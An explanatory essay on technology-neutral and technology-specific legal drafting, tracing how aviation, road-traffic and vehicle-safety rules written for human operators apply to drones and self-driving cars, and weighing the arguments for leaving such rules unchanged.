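# Technology-neutral and technology-specific drafting in rules for autonomous AI

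## How rules written for people come to cover machines

A technology-specific rule names the technology it governs, while a technology-neutral rule names a kind of conduct or a result, whatever tool is used. Lawyers have argued for decades over which kind to write, mostly for things like electronic signatures and telephone networks. The argument now matters for machines that act on their own, because a neutral rule written long ago for human operators may already govern them.

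An American aviation rule forbids any person to operate an aircraft carelessly or recklessly so as to endanger the life or property of another. In the fall of 2011 Raphael Pirker flew a remotely piloted model aircraft around the University of Virginia campus, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later ordered him to pay a $10,000 penalty under that rule. Pirker argued that the rule did not apply to his model, and an administrative law judge agreed. The judge objected that the FAA's reading would open even a paper airplane or a toy balsa glider to regulation, as PropertyCasualty360's *Grounded NTSB rules unmanned drone an aircraft subject to FAA rules* (2014) recounts. The FAA appealed to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which reversed the judge in *Huerta v. Pirker* (2014). The board relied on the plain language of the definition of an aircraft, "any device used for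 flight in the air" (quoted in Cooley's *NTSB Determines Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Are Within the FAA'S Jurisdiction*), which does not require a pilot on board.

Pirker was steering by remote control, so his case had a human operator in the ordinary sense. The rule would also apply, without a change of wording, if someone launched a drone that picked its own route and it flew at head height through a crowd. The drone would be an aircraft because it is a device used for flight. The person who launched it would, on a fairly natural reading, have operated it, and the people in the crowd would have been in danger. It would be harder to decide whether the launch was careless.

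An autonomous system is one that, once started, chooses what to do and does it without a person approving each action. A silent extension occurs when a rule written for human-operated machines also covers autonomous systems, though nobody decided that it should.

### Neutral and specific rules

A technology-neutral rule states an effect, a duty or a function without naming the technology that produces it. A technology-specific rule names or defines a technology and attaches consequences to it. Most rules fall somewhere between the two. *Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard, 2021) gives the example of a legislature that could ban AK-47s, guns, weapons, or any activity that might hurt others from a park, with each version more neutral than the last. A delivery robot that runs into a toddler falls outside the bans on AK-47s and guns, and almost certainly outside the ban on weapons. It may well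 fall under the ban on harmful activities, even though the drafter was very likely thinking of people throwing things.

The broad version covers more but is less clear. Everybody knows what an AK-47 is, while visitors could disagree about which activities might hurt others. But a technology-neutral rule need not be vague, because drafters choose separately how much technology to name and how much to leave to judgment. Crootof and Ard cite an ordinance against noise louder than 50 decibels between 10 pm and 7 am, which is neutral and exact, and a local law that tells users of leaf blowers to "exercise courtesy", which is technology-specific and vague.

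Birnhack argues in *Reverse Engineering Informational Privacy Law* that technology-neutral laws still rest on an image of a particular technology, and that lawmakers' hidden assumptions become visible only when a new technology arrives. The argument is about privacy law, but it applies with little adjustment to rules about operators, most of which assume a person with hands on the controls.

### Where the neutrality principle came from

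The principle developed because trade law often required documents and signatures, and electronic commerce had neither in the old sense. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) addressed this in its model law on electronic commerce through functional equivalence, under which the law treats two technologies alike if they do the same job. It took a similar approach in its 2001 model law on electronic signatures. Thompson (2011) notes in *The Neutralization of Harmony* that the drafters thought it better to describe the functions typical of one leading signature technology than to write any specific model of it into the text.

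European telecommunications law made technology neutrality a governing principle. Until 2002, telephone, cable and mobile networks each had their own body of rules. Rapid innovation had raised fears that separate rules would restore the barriers to entry that regulators were trying to remove. Kamecke and Koerber (2008) list neutrality among the five principles behind the European Union's 2002 framework, under which regulators would apply the same competition tests to every kind of network. In 2009 the EU extended the principle to radio spectrum licences. In theory, a company with an old licence for second-generation mobile service could then run a fourth-generation network on the same frequencies, but it still had to ask the regulator first, as Maxwell and Bourreau (2015) note in *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation*.

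The principle of technology neutrality has spread well beyond telecoms. In 2003, a United Nations summit in Geneva, with participants from 175 countries, called for a "technologically neutral" framework for the information society, and the General Assembly endorsed the declaration a year later. The phrase now appears in the European Commission's guidelines for lawmaking, the General Data Protection Regulation and the Digital Services Act. Almada, in *Technology neutrality in European Union digital regulation*, calls it a popular slogan.

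The principle of technology neutrality developed in response to choices between tools, such as paper and electronic files, or copper wire and radio. In each case a person or a company was using the tool, so the people who developed the principle had little reason to ask what should happen when the tool itself makes choices.

### What neutrality means

Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, complained that people who recommend neutrality mean different things by it. Koops (2006) had analyzed the slogan a year earlier in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (ICT is information and communication technology). According to Crootof and Ard, Koops found four aims in it, two of which concern the even-handed treatment of different technologies or of online and offline conduct. Combining those two leaves roughly three ideas: equal treatment, regulation of effects, and durability.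 They often appear together, which is probably why so few people separate them.

Equal treatment means that the law should not favour one technology over another that does the same work. In a passage that Thompson quotes, Reed argued that neutral rules on the same issue may need different wording and content to have equivalent effects on different technologies. A review on Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, gives an example from Reed's later work. Early courts treated internet providers like newspaper publishers, fully liable for defamatory material that other people had posted. Applying the same rule online and offline worked badly.

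Regulation of effects fixes the outcome but not the means. Engineers call this a performance standard, such as a limit on radio interference that applies to any equipment. The aviation rule against endangering others is largely of this type, so it extends easily to a drone without a pilot. Thompson objects that a legislature can never really regulate effects, because they do not exist when it writes the law. It can only describe functions and trust that the effects will follow. This objection seems a fair warning for anyone drafting rules for autonomous systems, whose conduct is hard to list in advance.

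Durability means that a rule outlasts the technology of its day. Koops found a trade-off between this aim and legal certainty. Legislation should abstract far enough from particular technologies to last, while still giving people adequate certainty about what the law requires now. The right balance depends on the goal of the rule, how turbulent the technology is, how urgently people need certainty, and how much room the text leaves for interpretation. Koops therefore answers the question in the paper's title with a heavily qualified yes.

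A rule can succeed on one of these counts and fail on another. A duty to "keep a proper lookout" might last a century and apply to ships of every design, yet place quite different demands on a ship that relies on a sailor and one that relies on a camera.

### When rule and technology come apart

Regulatory disconnection occurs when a rule's words or aims no longer fit the technology in use. Roger Brownsword and Morag Goodwin, whose textbook made connection a standard theme in the field, divide the regulator's task into getting connected to a new technology and staying connected as it develops.

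In *Regulatory connection I*, Brownsword and Goodwin (2012) warn against exaggerating the "regulatory void" that people lament when no law mentions their new device. General doctrines such as product liability are likely to apply anyway, as are some existing safety rules. This silent extension of existing rules is one reason new devices are rarely unregulated. Keeping rules connected to a technology as it changes is harder than connecting them in the first place. In *Regulatory connection II* (2012), they discuss a parliamentary proposal that Britain's food regulator should review its legislation on novel technologies every three years, and ask whether something better is possible. The remedies they consider include neutral drafting, delegating powers to a minister, and encouraging judges to read statutes by their purpose. They don't promise that any of these will succeed, and a rule flexible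 enough to keep up with the technology tends to leave people unsure how it applies to them.

A rule whose wording does not fit a new case needs a different repair from one whose purpose does not fit. *Of Horses and Other Animals of Cyberspace* (Leenes, 2019) illustrates the difference with a series of Dutch theft cases. In the 1921 case, a dentist in The Hague had tampered with his electricity meter. The criminal code punished the taking of "goods", which its drafters understood as things a person could pick up and carry off. The Supreme Court upheld the charge of theft, reasoning that the rule was meant to protect an owner's assets, that electricity had value, and that people could control and transfer it. A broad reading of "goods" was enough because the rule's purpose fitted the case, although its wording fitted badly.

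Computer data was another matter. Lower courts at first repeated the reasoning about electricity. Then in 1996 the Supreme Court considered a network manager who had copied files without permission, and held that data were not "goods", because the owner still had the originals. Theft law protects people against losing what they have, and here nobody had lost anything in that sense. Stretching the word further would have carried the rule into territory where its reason gave out. (In 2012 the same court accepted that a virtual mask and amulet in the online game Runescape could be stolen, since only one player at a time could hold them.)

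In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses (2007) sorts the legal problems caused by technological change into four kinds: a need for special new laws, uncertainty about how old rules apply, rules that cover too much or too little, and rules whose justifying premise no longer holds. Uncertainty is mostly a problem with a rule's wording, while the loss of a premise is a problem with its purpose. Rules that cover too much or too little fall in between, because their wording is clear but produces a result that their purpose does not support.

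Many silent extensions belong in that middle group if they turn out badly. People notice when a word plainly does not fit, and a lawsuit or an amendment follows, but they may never ask about the rule's aims when the word fits, as "aircraft" fitted Pirker's model.

Future-proofing is drafting a rule so that it stays effective as technology changes. It differs from neutrality, which is a property of the rule's wording when it is enacted, though writers often treat the two as the same. Bennett Moses argues that neutral drafting can secure proper treatment for existing technologies but cannot be relied on once they change. The better goal is a legal system whose agencies, courts and law reform bodies keep treating technologies fairly as they evolve. A neutral rule can become outdated if its premise fails, while a specific rule can stay effective for a long time if somebody has the duty to update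 it. *Technology neutrality as a way to future proof regulation*, a study of the EU's AI Act, similarly treats neutrality as only one influence on whether a law lasts.

### What autonomy changes

Most technological change gives people a new tool to operate, but an autonomous machine acts without anyone operating it. Chesterman (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy*, uses cars to distinguish autonomy from automation. Cruise control is automated because it holds the speed while a driver supervises and remains in active control. An autonomous vehicle can make decisions without input from a driver, and may not have one.

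Transport law generally presupposes a driver, a pilot or a captain. Sometimes this is explicit, as when some countries define a "ship" as a manned vessel, or when the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires that every moving vehicle "shall have a driver". More often, Chesterman observes, it is implicit, either because the drafters took a person in charge for granted or because without one there would be nobody to hold to account. The Vienna rule is neutral about what propels the vehicle but specific about who must be in charge of it. A drafter can be neutral about the machine without considering the addressee, meaning the person or body whom the rule commands or permits to act.

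In Chesterman's assessment, civil liability can mostly handle vehicles without a human driver, because it allocates the cost of an injury, and that cost can pass to a manufacturer or an insurer if no driver is at fault. Criminal law handles them much less well, because it apportions blame and most traffic offences are aimed at a human driver. Drivers may also have to keep the vehicle roadworthy, report accidents and make sure that children wear seatbelts, and software can drive perfectly without doing any of these things.

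Putting a person in the driver's seat can satisfy the wording of a rule that requires a driver without providing the protection the rule was meant to secure. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. A safety driver sat behind the wheel, as road law expected, but the police concluded that she had most likely been streaming a television show for the previous twenty minutes. Chesterman concludes more generally that people who are not actively driving are unlikely to stay attentive enough to take over in an emergency.

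Chesterman distinguishes accident risk from two other concerns that arise when a machine replaces the human actor. For weapons, the concern is whether a machine may morally decide to kill, however accurate it is. For decisions by public authorities, it is whether an official may legitimately hand to an algorithm a power that the law gave to the official. A rule based only on effects can address accident risk but miss both of these concerns, because they are about who made the decision and can arise even when the outcome is the same.

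The drafter therefore first checks whether a rule already covers an autonomous system, then judges whether it should. Next, the drafter chooses the wording, which may mean leaving the old text alone, and then arranges how to keep it current.

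## Checking whether an existing rule covers an autonomous system

A drafter can check an old rule by putting five questions to its text:

1. Whom does the rule address?
2. What act does it name?
3. What state of mind does it require?
4. What physical control does it assume?
5. How do officials enforce it?

Road traffic law is a good area for practice because robotaxis already carry passengers in many American cities and lawmakers have worked on autonomous vehicles for over a decade. In 2016 the American vehicle safety regulator agreed that software could be a car's "driver", but the car still failed the safety standards because other provisions were written for a driver with feet. All five questions are therefore worth asking, even when an early answer looks decisive.

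### Whom the rule addresses

Most traffic rules apply to the driver. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, defined as "any person who drives" one, who must be able to control it at all times. *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CAV)*, a guide from WMG, a University of Warwick department, interprets the treaty as requiring a human to remain in full control at all times and bear responsibility. On that reading, the treaty already covers self-driving cars, and a member country that allowed one on its roads would breach its obligations.

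The member countries have amended the treaty twice to allow for automation. The amendment that took effect in March 2016 accepts systems that influence how a vehicle is driven if they meet international technical rules or the driver can override them or switch them off. It still requires a driver but relaxes what counts as control. Article 34bis, in force since July 2022, is a deeming clause, meaning that it treats one thing as another for legal purposes. It treats the requirement for a driver as satisfied while the vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with domestic technical rules and with domestic law on its operation. This applies only within the country that made those rules. Article 34bis does not assign the driver's other duties, such as stopping after an accident, to anyone else, so each country has to settle that for itself.

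The United States never joined the 1968 treaty, but its regulator faced the same problem. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issues the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. These apply to manufacturers, who must certify that their vehicles comply, but many of them refer to "the driver", often to specify where a control or warning light must go. In November 2015, Google, which was developing a car with no steering wheel or pedals, asked NHTSA who the driver of such a car would be. Google suggested several answers. NHTSA could treat the word as meaningless for this car, so that provisions mentioning a driver would not apply. It could treat the software as the driver. Or, for some provisions, it could treat the left front seat as the driver's position, whether or not the person sitting there could control anything.

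NHTSA's regulations define a driver as an "occupant" who is "seated immediately behind the steering control system". No person in Google's self-driving car could fit that description, so NHTSA (2016) applied the word to "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving", which was the software.

This was a bold reading, since software does not occupy a seat in a car. It also helped Google less than it might seem, because the provisions that use the word "driver" still applied, and Google had to show that its software could do whatever they required of a human driver. Those provisions would have stopped applying if the word had been meaningless.

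### What act the rule names

The verb can matter as much as the addressee. "To drive" suggests continuous handling of the vehicle, which nobody does in a robotaxi. A California statute of 2012 avoids this problem by defining the operator of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, the person who "causes the autonomous technology to engage". The relevant act is then switching the system on, which somebody could do remotely. California's parking rule already covers an empty car in front of a fire station, because it forbids a person to stop, park or leave a vehicle in certain places "whether attended or unattended".

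A rule written in the passive voice can cover an autonomous system because it leaves open who or what must act, whether or not the drafter intended that. One American standard, meant to stop parked cars from rolling away, calls for a system that requires the service brake "to be depressed" before the transmission can leave park. NHTSA agreed that the wording does not specify what must press the brake, so software could do it.

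A rule may also attach a second requirement to the act. In Britain, anyone who drives a motor vehicle on a road must hold a valid licence and be physically fit to drive. A passenger in a car that drives itself is arguably not driving and needs no licence, while software cannot apply for one. The licensing rule therefore does not cover the system, and nothing checks its competence unless another rule does. California now requires the manufacturer to demonstrate that competence. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' announcement *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, a maker of light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, and prepare a structured case that the vehicle is safe, before it can deploy commercially.

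### What state of mind it requires

Some traffic offences require no particular state of mind. A British driver who exceeds the speed limit commits an offence whether or not they noticed the sign. Such rules are easy to apply to machines once there is someone to hold responsible.

In British prosecutions for careless or dangerous driving, the court compares the driving with what it would expect of a competent and careful driver, and it need not establish what the defendant was thinking. It could apply the same standard to a computer's driving, although prosecutors would still have to charge a person with the offence.

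California's reckless driving offence is harder to extend to driverless cars. It requires "willful or wanton disregard for the safety of persons or property", and software does not disregard anything in the sense that criminal courts use. An engineer who released a dangerous update might well have shown such disregard, but was probably not driving. The offence most likely does not cover a driverless car unless a prosecutor can find one person who both counts as the operator and had the required attitude.

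When a rule judges a machine by comparison, the drafter should also ask what the machine is compared with. Channon (2019), in *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, reports the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith's proposal that an automated vehicle has behaved unreasonably if either a human driver or a comparable automated system could have done better in the same circumstances. The comparison with other systems would become stricter as the technology improved, with no change to the rule's wording.

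A negligence rule can also cover a trip in an automated car but make an unexpected person liable. WMG notes that some European criminal codes appear to let prosecutors charge the human driver or the owner, even if the car was in fully automated mode.

### What physical control it assumes

Google's request was least successful on this question, because accepting the software as the driver did not help where a standard mentioned a hand, a foot or a steering wheel. The table gives the main provisions Google asked about and the answers it received.

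| Subject | Wording of the standard | NHTSA's answer in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Service brakes | Activated "by means of a foot control" | Not met, because the car has no such control |
| Headlamp beams | Switched by "a simple movement of the driver's hand or foot" | Not met |
| Turn signals | Cancelled by steering wheel rotation and by a "manually operated control" | Automatic cancelling fits the intent, but the manual control is missing |
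| Stability control | Tests measure "steering wheel angle" | No certification possible without a wheel |
| Leaving park | Service brake has "to be depressed" first | Software may do it, but NHTSA needs more information and a test |
| Dashboard controls | "Operable by" the driver | Software may be the driver, but NHTSA has no test |

NHTSA accepted Google's claim that the software could brake the car electronically and stop it safely, but replied that this could not overcome the rule's plain language. An agency may clarify an existing rule through interpretation, but it may not contradict the text, even if it thinks doing so would be sound policy. Amending the text requires a rulemaking, with a published proposal and public comment.

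NHTSA was not entirely consistent. It looked past the plain words "occupant" and "seated" to treat the software as the driver, but it held Google to the plain words of the brake rule. The reason may be that nobody in Google's car met the definition of a driver, which left room for a sensible substitute, while the brake rule had a clear result that Google disliked. A drafter can expect regulators and courts to read an old rule more generously when it leaves a gap than when its result is clear but unwelcome.

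NHTSA also confirmed that no federal standard expressly requires a steering wheel. The obstacle to cars without one came from scattered references to wheels, pedals and hands in standards about other things, so a search for "steering wheel" alone would have missed many of them.

A rule that looks technology-neutral can still assume that a driver will press a pedal. A limit on stopping distance seems to apply to any car, whatever drives it, but the American brake standard measures that distance from the moment physical force reaches the pedal. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that a June 2026 proposal would keep the same distance but add a second starting point for cars without pedals, the moment the system transmits the electronic braking command.

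### How officials enforce it

A rule's wording can cover a machine even when officials have no way to apply the rule to it. In its 2016 answer to Google about dashboard controls, NHTSA treated the software as the driver, which meant that warning lights had to be "visible to" the software. NHTSA had no way to test whether they were, so it concluded that Google could not validly certify its car to such provisions until a test existed.

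NHTSA (2020) later withdrew that conclusion and said that manufacturers need not design their vehicles to work with the agency's test procedures. A company may now certify a design that those procedures cannot test, and any dispute about whether it was right to do so comes afterwards.

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo robotaxi for an illegal U-turn and found nobody to ticket. They had to contact the company instead, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Self-driving cars could receive notices of traffic violations under new law*. In California, a ticket for a moving violation goes to the driver, who signs a promise to appear in court. A parking ticket goes on the car, and the registered owner is responsible for it. The state could therefore penalize a robotaxi for illegal parking but had no equivalent procedure for moving violations such as running a red light.

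The legislature responded with Assembly Bill 1777, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2024. Since July 1, 2026, an officer who sees an apparent traffic violation may issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out the procedure. The officer may tell the vehicle's remote operator that a notice is coming, and either leaves it in the car with the registration and insurance papers or hands it to a company representative who comes to the scene. The manufacturer must send the notice to the department within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks the incident for priority review because the driving appeared to put others at risk of injury. A manufacturer that misses the deadline may have its permit restricted, suspended or revoked.

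A notice under the bill carries no specific penalty, whereas a human driver would face a fine. The bill therefore does not fully treat driverless cars "as if there was a real person behind the wheel", as Assemblymember Phil Ting, who wrote it, said it would. The Washington Times (2026), citing the department's statement, reported that the department investigates, decides what the company must fix, and can act against the permit if the company fails to do so.

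Acting against the permit can be a far heavier sanction than a fine. On November 11, 2026, the department barred Waymo from every freeway in California, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three of the company's cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and that another incident, on Highway 280, involved a car and highway patrol vehicles. Police could not bar a whole group of cars because of one human driver's mistakes. But such a ban is too severe a response to a single illegal U-turn, so the notices may prove useful in those cases.

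### Covered, not covered or uncertain

A rule covers an autonomous system if the person or company it addresses exists no matter who or what is driving, if it specifies a result that an outsider can observe, and if it doesn't mention a mental state or body part. American requirements for external lamps and reflectors are a clear example, because they address the manufacturer and concern equipment that anyone can inspect. Google accepted from the start that its car had to meet them.

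A rule can cover a machine that cannot comply with it. The brake standard applies to light vehicles in general, so it covered Google's car even though the car could not meet it. The standard was written to make brakes usable for people, and without mentioning cars that no person would brake, it effectively banned them. Someone who sees that a machine cannot meet a requirement may wrongly conclude that the requirement does not apply to it.

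A rule does not cover the system if nobody involved fits the description of the person it addresses, if nobody performed the act, or if the offence requires a mental state that nobody had. British driver licensing rules and California's reckless driving offence probably fail to cover autonomous systems for such reasons. California's ordinary moving violations are harder to classify because the 2012 statute supplied an "operator" even for an empty car, so the rules of conduct arguably applied all along and only the ticketing procedure failed. This distinction made no difference to the officer at the roadside, but in such a case a drafter needs to fix only the procedure and can leave the traffic code alone.

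The result is uncertain if two readings fit the rule's words and lead to different outcomes. Other signs of uncertainty are an official interpretation limited to one set of facts, the lack of a court ruling or a test, and a company that has begun to act on its own reading. Tesla's Cybercab, which has no conventional steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, shows all of these. Tesla began commercial service with a few of the cars in Austin, Texas, on September 3, 2026, after telling NHTSA that it had certified them to all "applicable" standards. NHTSA opened an audit the same day. In *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), it asks, among other things, how far the certification depended on Tesla's decision that certain standards did not apply. Tesla maintains that the rules on manual controls do not bind the car, according to DaSilva's *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit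 With NHTSA Safety Probe* (2026).

Tesla's position resembles Google's suggestion, which NHTSA did not take up in 2016, that provisions written around a driver do not apply when there is none. But NHTSA's letter to Google is weak authority against Tesla, because it was expressly limited to Google's facts and open to revision, and the agency has since abandoned part of its reasoning. The words "foot control" are a stronger obstacle because they have not changed. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing, warned manufacturers in June that the existing brake requirements continue to apply until a final rule takes effect.

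Tesla had until October 30 to respond to the audit, and no outcome was public by early December. Meanwhile, it opened its Cybercab service in Dallas in November and planned to start in Miami on December 10, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确* (2026). Where companies certify their own compliance, an uncertain rule favours them until the regulator acts. Under a system of prior approval, the same uncertainty would probably have kept the Cybercab off the road.

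### New responsible parties in Britain

Britain has dealt with the absence of a human driver in two statutes. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 settles who pays the victim of an accident. British motor insurance traditionally covered the driver's liability, so if no driver was at fault, the victim might have had to pursue the manufacturer under product liability law. Channon identifies three problems with such a claim. The manufacturer could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Product liability policies would have covered claims only during the first ten years of a product's life. It was also unclear whether software counted as a product, which might have depended on whether it was delivered on a disk or over the air.

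Under the 2018 Act, a single policy covers both driver and vehicle. If an insured car causes an accident while "driving itself", the insurer compensates the victim first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else liable. The Act deliberately leaves existing law to determine who is finally responsible. Channon thinks Parliament kept its definitions broad so that they would still fit a technology that was not yet on sale, and worries that victims will struggle to understand their legal position.

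The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out who is responsible when a vehicle drives itself. The government must authorise the vehicle before it may lawfully do so, and a company called the authorised self-driving entity takes responsibility for how it behaves. A person who sits ready to take control, called the "user-in-charge", cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself, but keeps duties such as insurance and must take over when the car gives a proper warning. On journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the vehicle.

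The 2024 Act divides the driver's duties, which the old traffic rules placed on one person, among several parties. It also resolves the question about state of mind by setting a safety standard instead. The government must frame its safety principles so that authorized vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and regulators can fine a company or suspend its authorization. California's notices do less, because they let the police notify the manufacturer but do not specify which of a driver's many duties it has taken on.

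### What the repairs cost in years

NHTSA took twelve weeks to decide that software could be a driver. Changes that required new rule text took much longer, as the following table shows. The starting dates are somewhat arbitrary because there is no official date on which a rule stops fitting the technology.

| Repair | Starting point | Completion | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading software as the "driver" in US standards | Google's request, November 2015 | February 2016 | 12 weeks |
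| US crash protection rules for cars without manual controls | Request for comment, February 2018 | Final rule, March 2022 | 4 years |
| Vienna Convention, up to Article 34bis | Work on the earlier amendment, 2014 | July 2022 | 8 years |
| California's notices to manufacturers | Driverless testing allowed, April 2018 | July 2026 | 8 years |
| Britain's new responsible parties | Law Commission review, 2018 | Planned for the second half of 2027 | About 9 years |
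| US rule on foot-operated brakes | Letter to Google, February 2016 | Still pending in December 2026 | Nearly 11 years so far |

The brake rule is the most telling entry because the regulator identified at the start the exact words that caused the trouble. After the letter to Google, it asked the public about regulatory barriers in February 2018 and sought further comment on testing in May 2019. The 2022 rule on crash protection defined "manually operated driving controls", a term that later proposals use to separate cars that a person can drive from cars that nobody can. NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) describes this history and proposes dropping the gear display from cars without such controls. (FMVSS stands for the federal safety standards and ADS for automated driving system.) The display is meant to keep a driver from mistaking the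 gear, but in these cars the software does the shifting and already has that information.

Proposals on windshield wipers and defrosters, tires and rims, and finally brakes followed within months. The brake proposal, issued on June 26, 2026, would keep the foot pedal requirement only for cars with manual controls and require onboard systems to control braking in the others. A parking brake would still have to hold the car on a 20 percent slope for five minutes. The brake warning light, which must now be in the driver's view, would have to be visible from every seat. NHTSA gave the public an extra 30 days to comment.

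By early December the agency had proposed changes to six standards, and its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said he hoped to issue final rules soon, according to IT之家. None of the six standards directly tests how well the software drives. The agency is developing a separate standard for that, with pilot tests at intersections.

In its letter to Google, NHTSA conceded that rulemaking can be too slow as a first response to fast-moving technology and recommended exemptions in the meantime. A manufacturer can obtain one by showing that its design is as safe as the standard requires. Exemptions have worked on a limited scale. Funk (2026) reported in *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* that in July 2026 regulators cleared Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles without steering wheels over two years. Amazon hopes eventually to build as many as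 10,000 a year.

Delays this long have happened before in motoring. According to Channon, cars arrived on British roads in 1895, and Parliament took 35 years to address their insurance. The resulting law had so many loopholes that insurers could still refuse to pay injured third parties, and victims of uninsured drivers waited another 16 years for a compensation fund.

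## Judging whether that coverage is a flaw or a feature

Fixing an old rule can take a decade, so the way it happens to cover autonomous systems may remain law for years. Some of that coverage is welcome, as when the aviation rule against endangering people applies to drones as well as piloted aircraft. Other coverage does harm, as when a brake standard that assumed drivers would brake by foot effectively banned cars without pedals. Crootof and Ard distinguish uncertainty about whether a law applies from uncertainty about whether it can still achieve its aims.

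### The case for leaving an old rule alone

In 2023 Rohit Chopra, who then ran the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, said there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes him in defending generally applicable law, which targets a harm such as fraud or discrimination whatever tool the wrongdoer uses. Courts sanctioned lawyers under existing professional rules for filing briefs that cited cases an AI model had made up, without needing a new statute on chatbots. If old rules did not cover technologies they don't mention, uses of a new machine could escape the law until a legislature acted.

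Cato also concedes that some old rules will fit AI badly and agencies may read their own rules overzealously. There is no benefit in closing a gap with a rule that bans a safe machine for no good reason.

In *The Reasonable Robot* (2020), law professor Ryan Abbott argues on fairness grounds that the law should not discriminate between people and AI systems that do the same work. American employers pay payroll tax on a worker's wages but not on the software that replaces the worker, so the tax system can make automation profitable even where the software is no better at the job. Dickinson and Frazier apply similar reasoning to defamation in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (2025). They argue that liability has always depended on whether someone culpably released a false and damaging statement, not on whether a human wrote it. Courts can therefore apply the ordinary rule to a company that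 designs a chatbot defectively or keeps publishing falsehoods it knows about.

That argument depends largely on the word "culpably". Fault is easy to find when a company ignores complaints. But if a chatbot invents a crime that nobody at the company has heard of, the court has to search for a person at fault, much as a prosecutor would after a robotaxi drives recklessly.

Equal treatment is also hard to define. Craig (2016), in *Technological Neutrality*, distinguishes neutrality from "technology blindness", which ignores differences between old and new technologies and so produces unequal results. Canadian copyright cases show that the outcome depends heavily on how broadly judges compare the technologies. On a narrow reading, judges only apply the statute's words to the new activity, as the Supreme Court of Canada did in 2015 when it held that the digital copies a broadcaster makes in preparing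 a licensed broadcast are reproductions like any other. On a functional reading, they seek the same outcome for technologies that do the same job. Craig prefers a still broader reading, in which judges ask whether applying the right to the new technology serves the purposes of copyright. On that view, equal treatment supports silently extending a rule to machines only after somebody has checked that the machine's act resembles the human one in the ways that matter to the rule.

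Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* defends general rules mainly on the ground that they last. Contract, tort and criminal law predate the technologies they now govern. Dickinson wants any legal response to new technology to be "rare, modest, and general" because legislators forecast poorly and agencies are slow to correct their mistakes. Dickinson and Frazier give the example of bills in California and New York that tied duties to the amount of computing power used to train an AI model. The sponsors meant to reach only the largest models, but many more have passed the thresholds or soon will.

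They are probably right about thresholds. But tort law has lasted partly because judges keep adjusting it case by case, and no judge adjusts a rule that requires a foot control. Durability is therefore a much stronger argument for broad standards such as reasonable care than for old rules in general.

Dickinson's other main argument concerns capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. Large companies have more to gain from shaping a technology law than any single voter has to lose, and they can afford to comply with it. The small social network Bluesky stopped operating in Mississippi after the state required social media platforms to verify users' ages. With older rules, at least, an industry cannot have shaped a law that legislators passed before the industry existed.

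A technology-neutral law may still favour the industries that existed when it was written. Duke University Libraries' *Coming clean on technological neutrality* also criticises established companies, which tend to invoke neutrality selectively. The plaintiffs who sued Georgia State University over electronic course readings relied on the neutrality of copyright law. But when neutrality seemed to favour Aereo, a company that streamed broadcast television, a former head of the US Copyright Office argued on behalf of rights holders that new technologies should be treated as illegal until legislators had examined them.

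### The case against

Silent extension means that nobody decided whether the old rule should cover the new technology. Courts usually apply old law to new technology by analogy, and Crootof and Ard warn that an analogy can become entrenched after its basis has weakened. They cite a 2013 decision in which the US Supreme Court dismissed concerns about DNA swabs by calling the swabs the "21st-century equivalent" of fingerprinting. A swab can reveal far more about a person than a fingerprint can. Crootof and Ard want lawyers to state such comparisons openly and revisit them regularly, but with a silent extension there may be no stated comparison to revisit.

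A legislature can answer that it did decide to cover new technology, in advance and in general terms. The US Copyright Act of 1976, for example, protects works in any medium "now known or later developed". That answer is fair for copyright, where Congress was deciding about unknown media. But a decision to cover unknown tools gives little guidance on whether the same rule should apply when the tool chooses what to do.

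Greenberg (2016), in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, used the same statute to argue that neutral words carry old assumptions, as Birnhack had argued about privacy law. Linford (2016), in *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing*, summarizes his objections as four problems and replies to each:

- **Prediction.** Legislators cannot know what it will cost to apply old law to a technology they have not imagined. Linford agrees, but thinks that a list of covered technologies would tie the law to old devices even more tightly.
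- **Penumbra.** A broad law has a wide border where nobody knows whether it applies, and Congress leaves it alone because a neutral law supposedly needs no updating. Linford replies that a law with many narrow categories has many borders.
- **Perspective.** Judges reach different results depending on whether they look at a machine's inner workings or its output. Napster, Aimster and Grokster all let people download music without paying, yet courts found different grounds for liability, partly because the systems had different designs. Linford's reply is that specific rules move this problem from courts to Congress or an agency.
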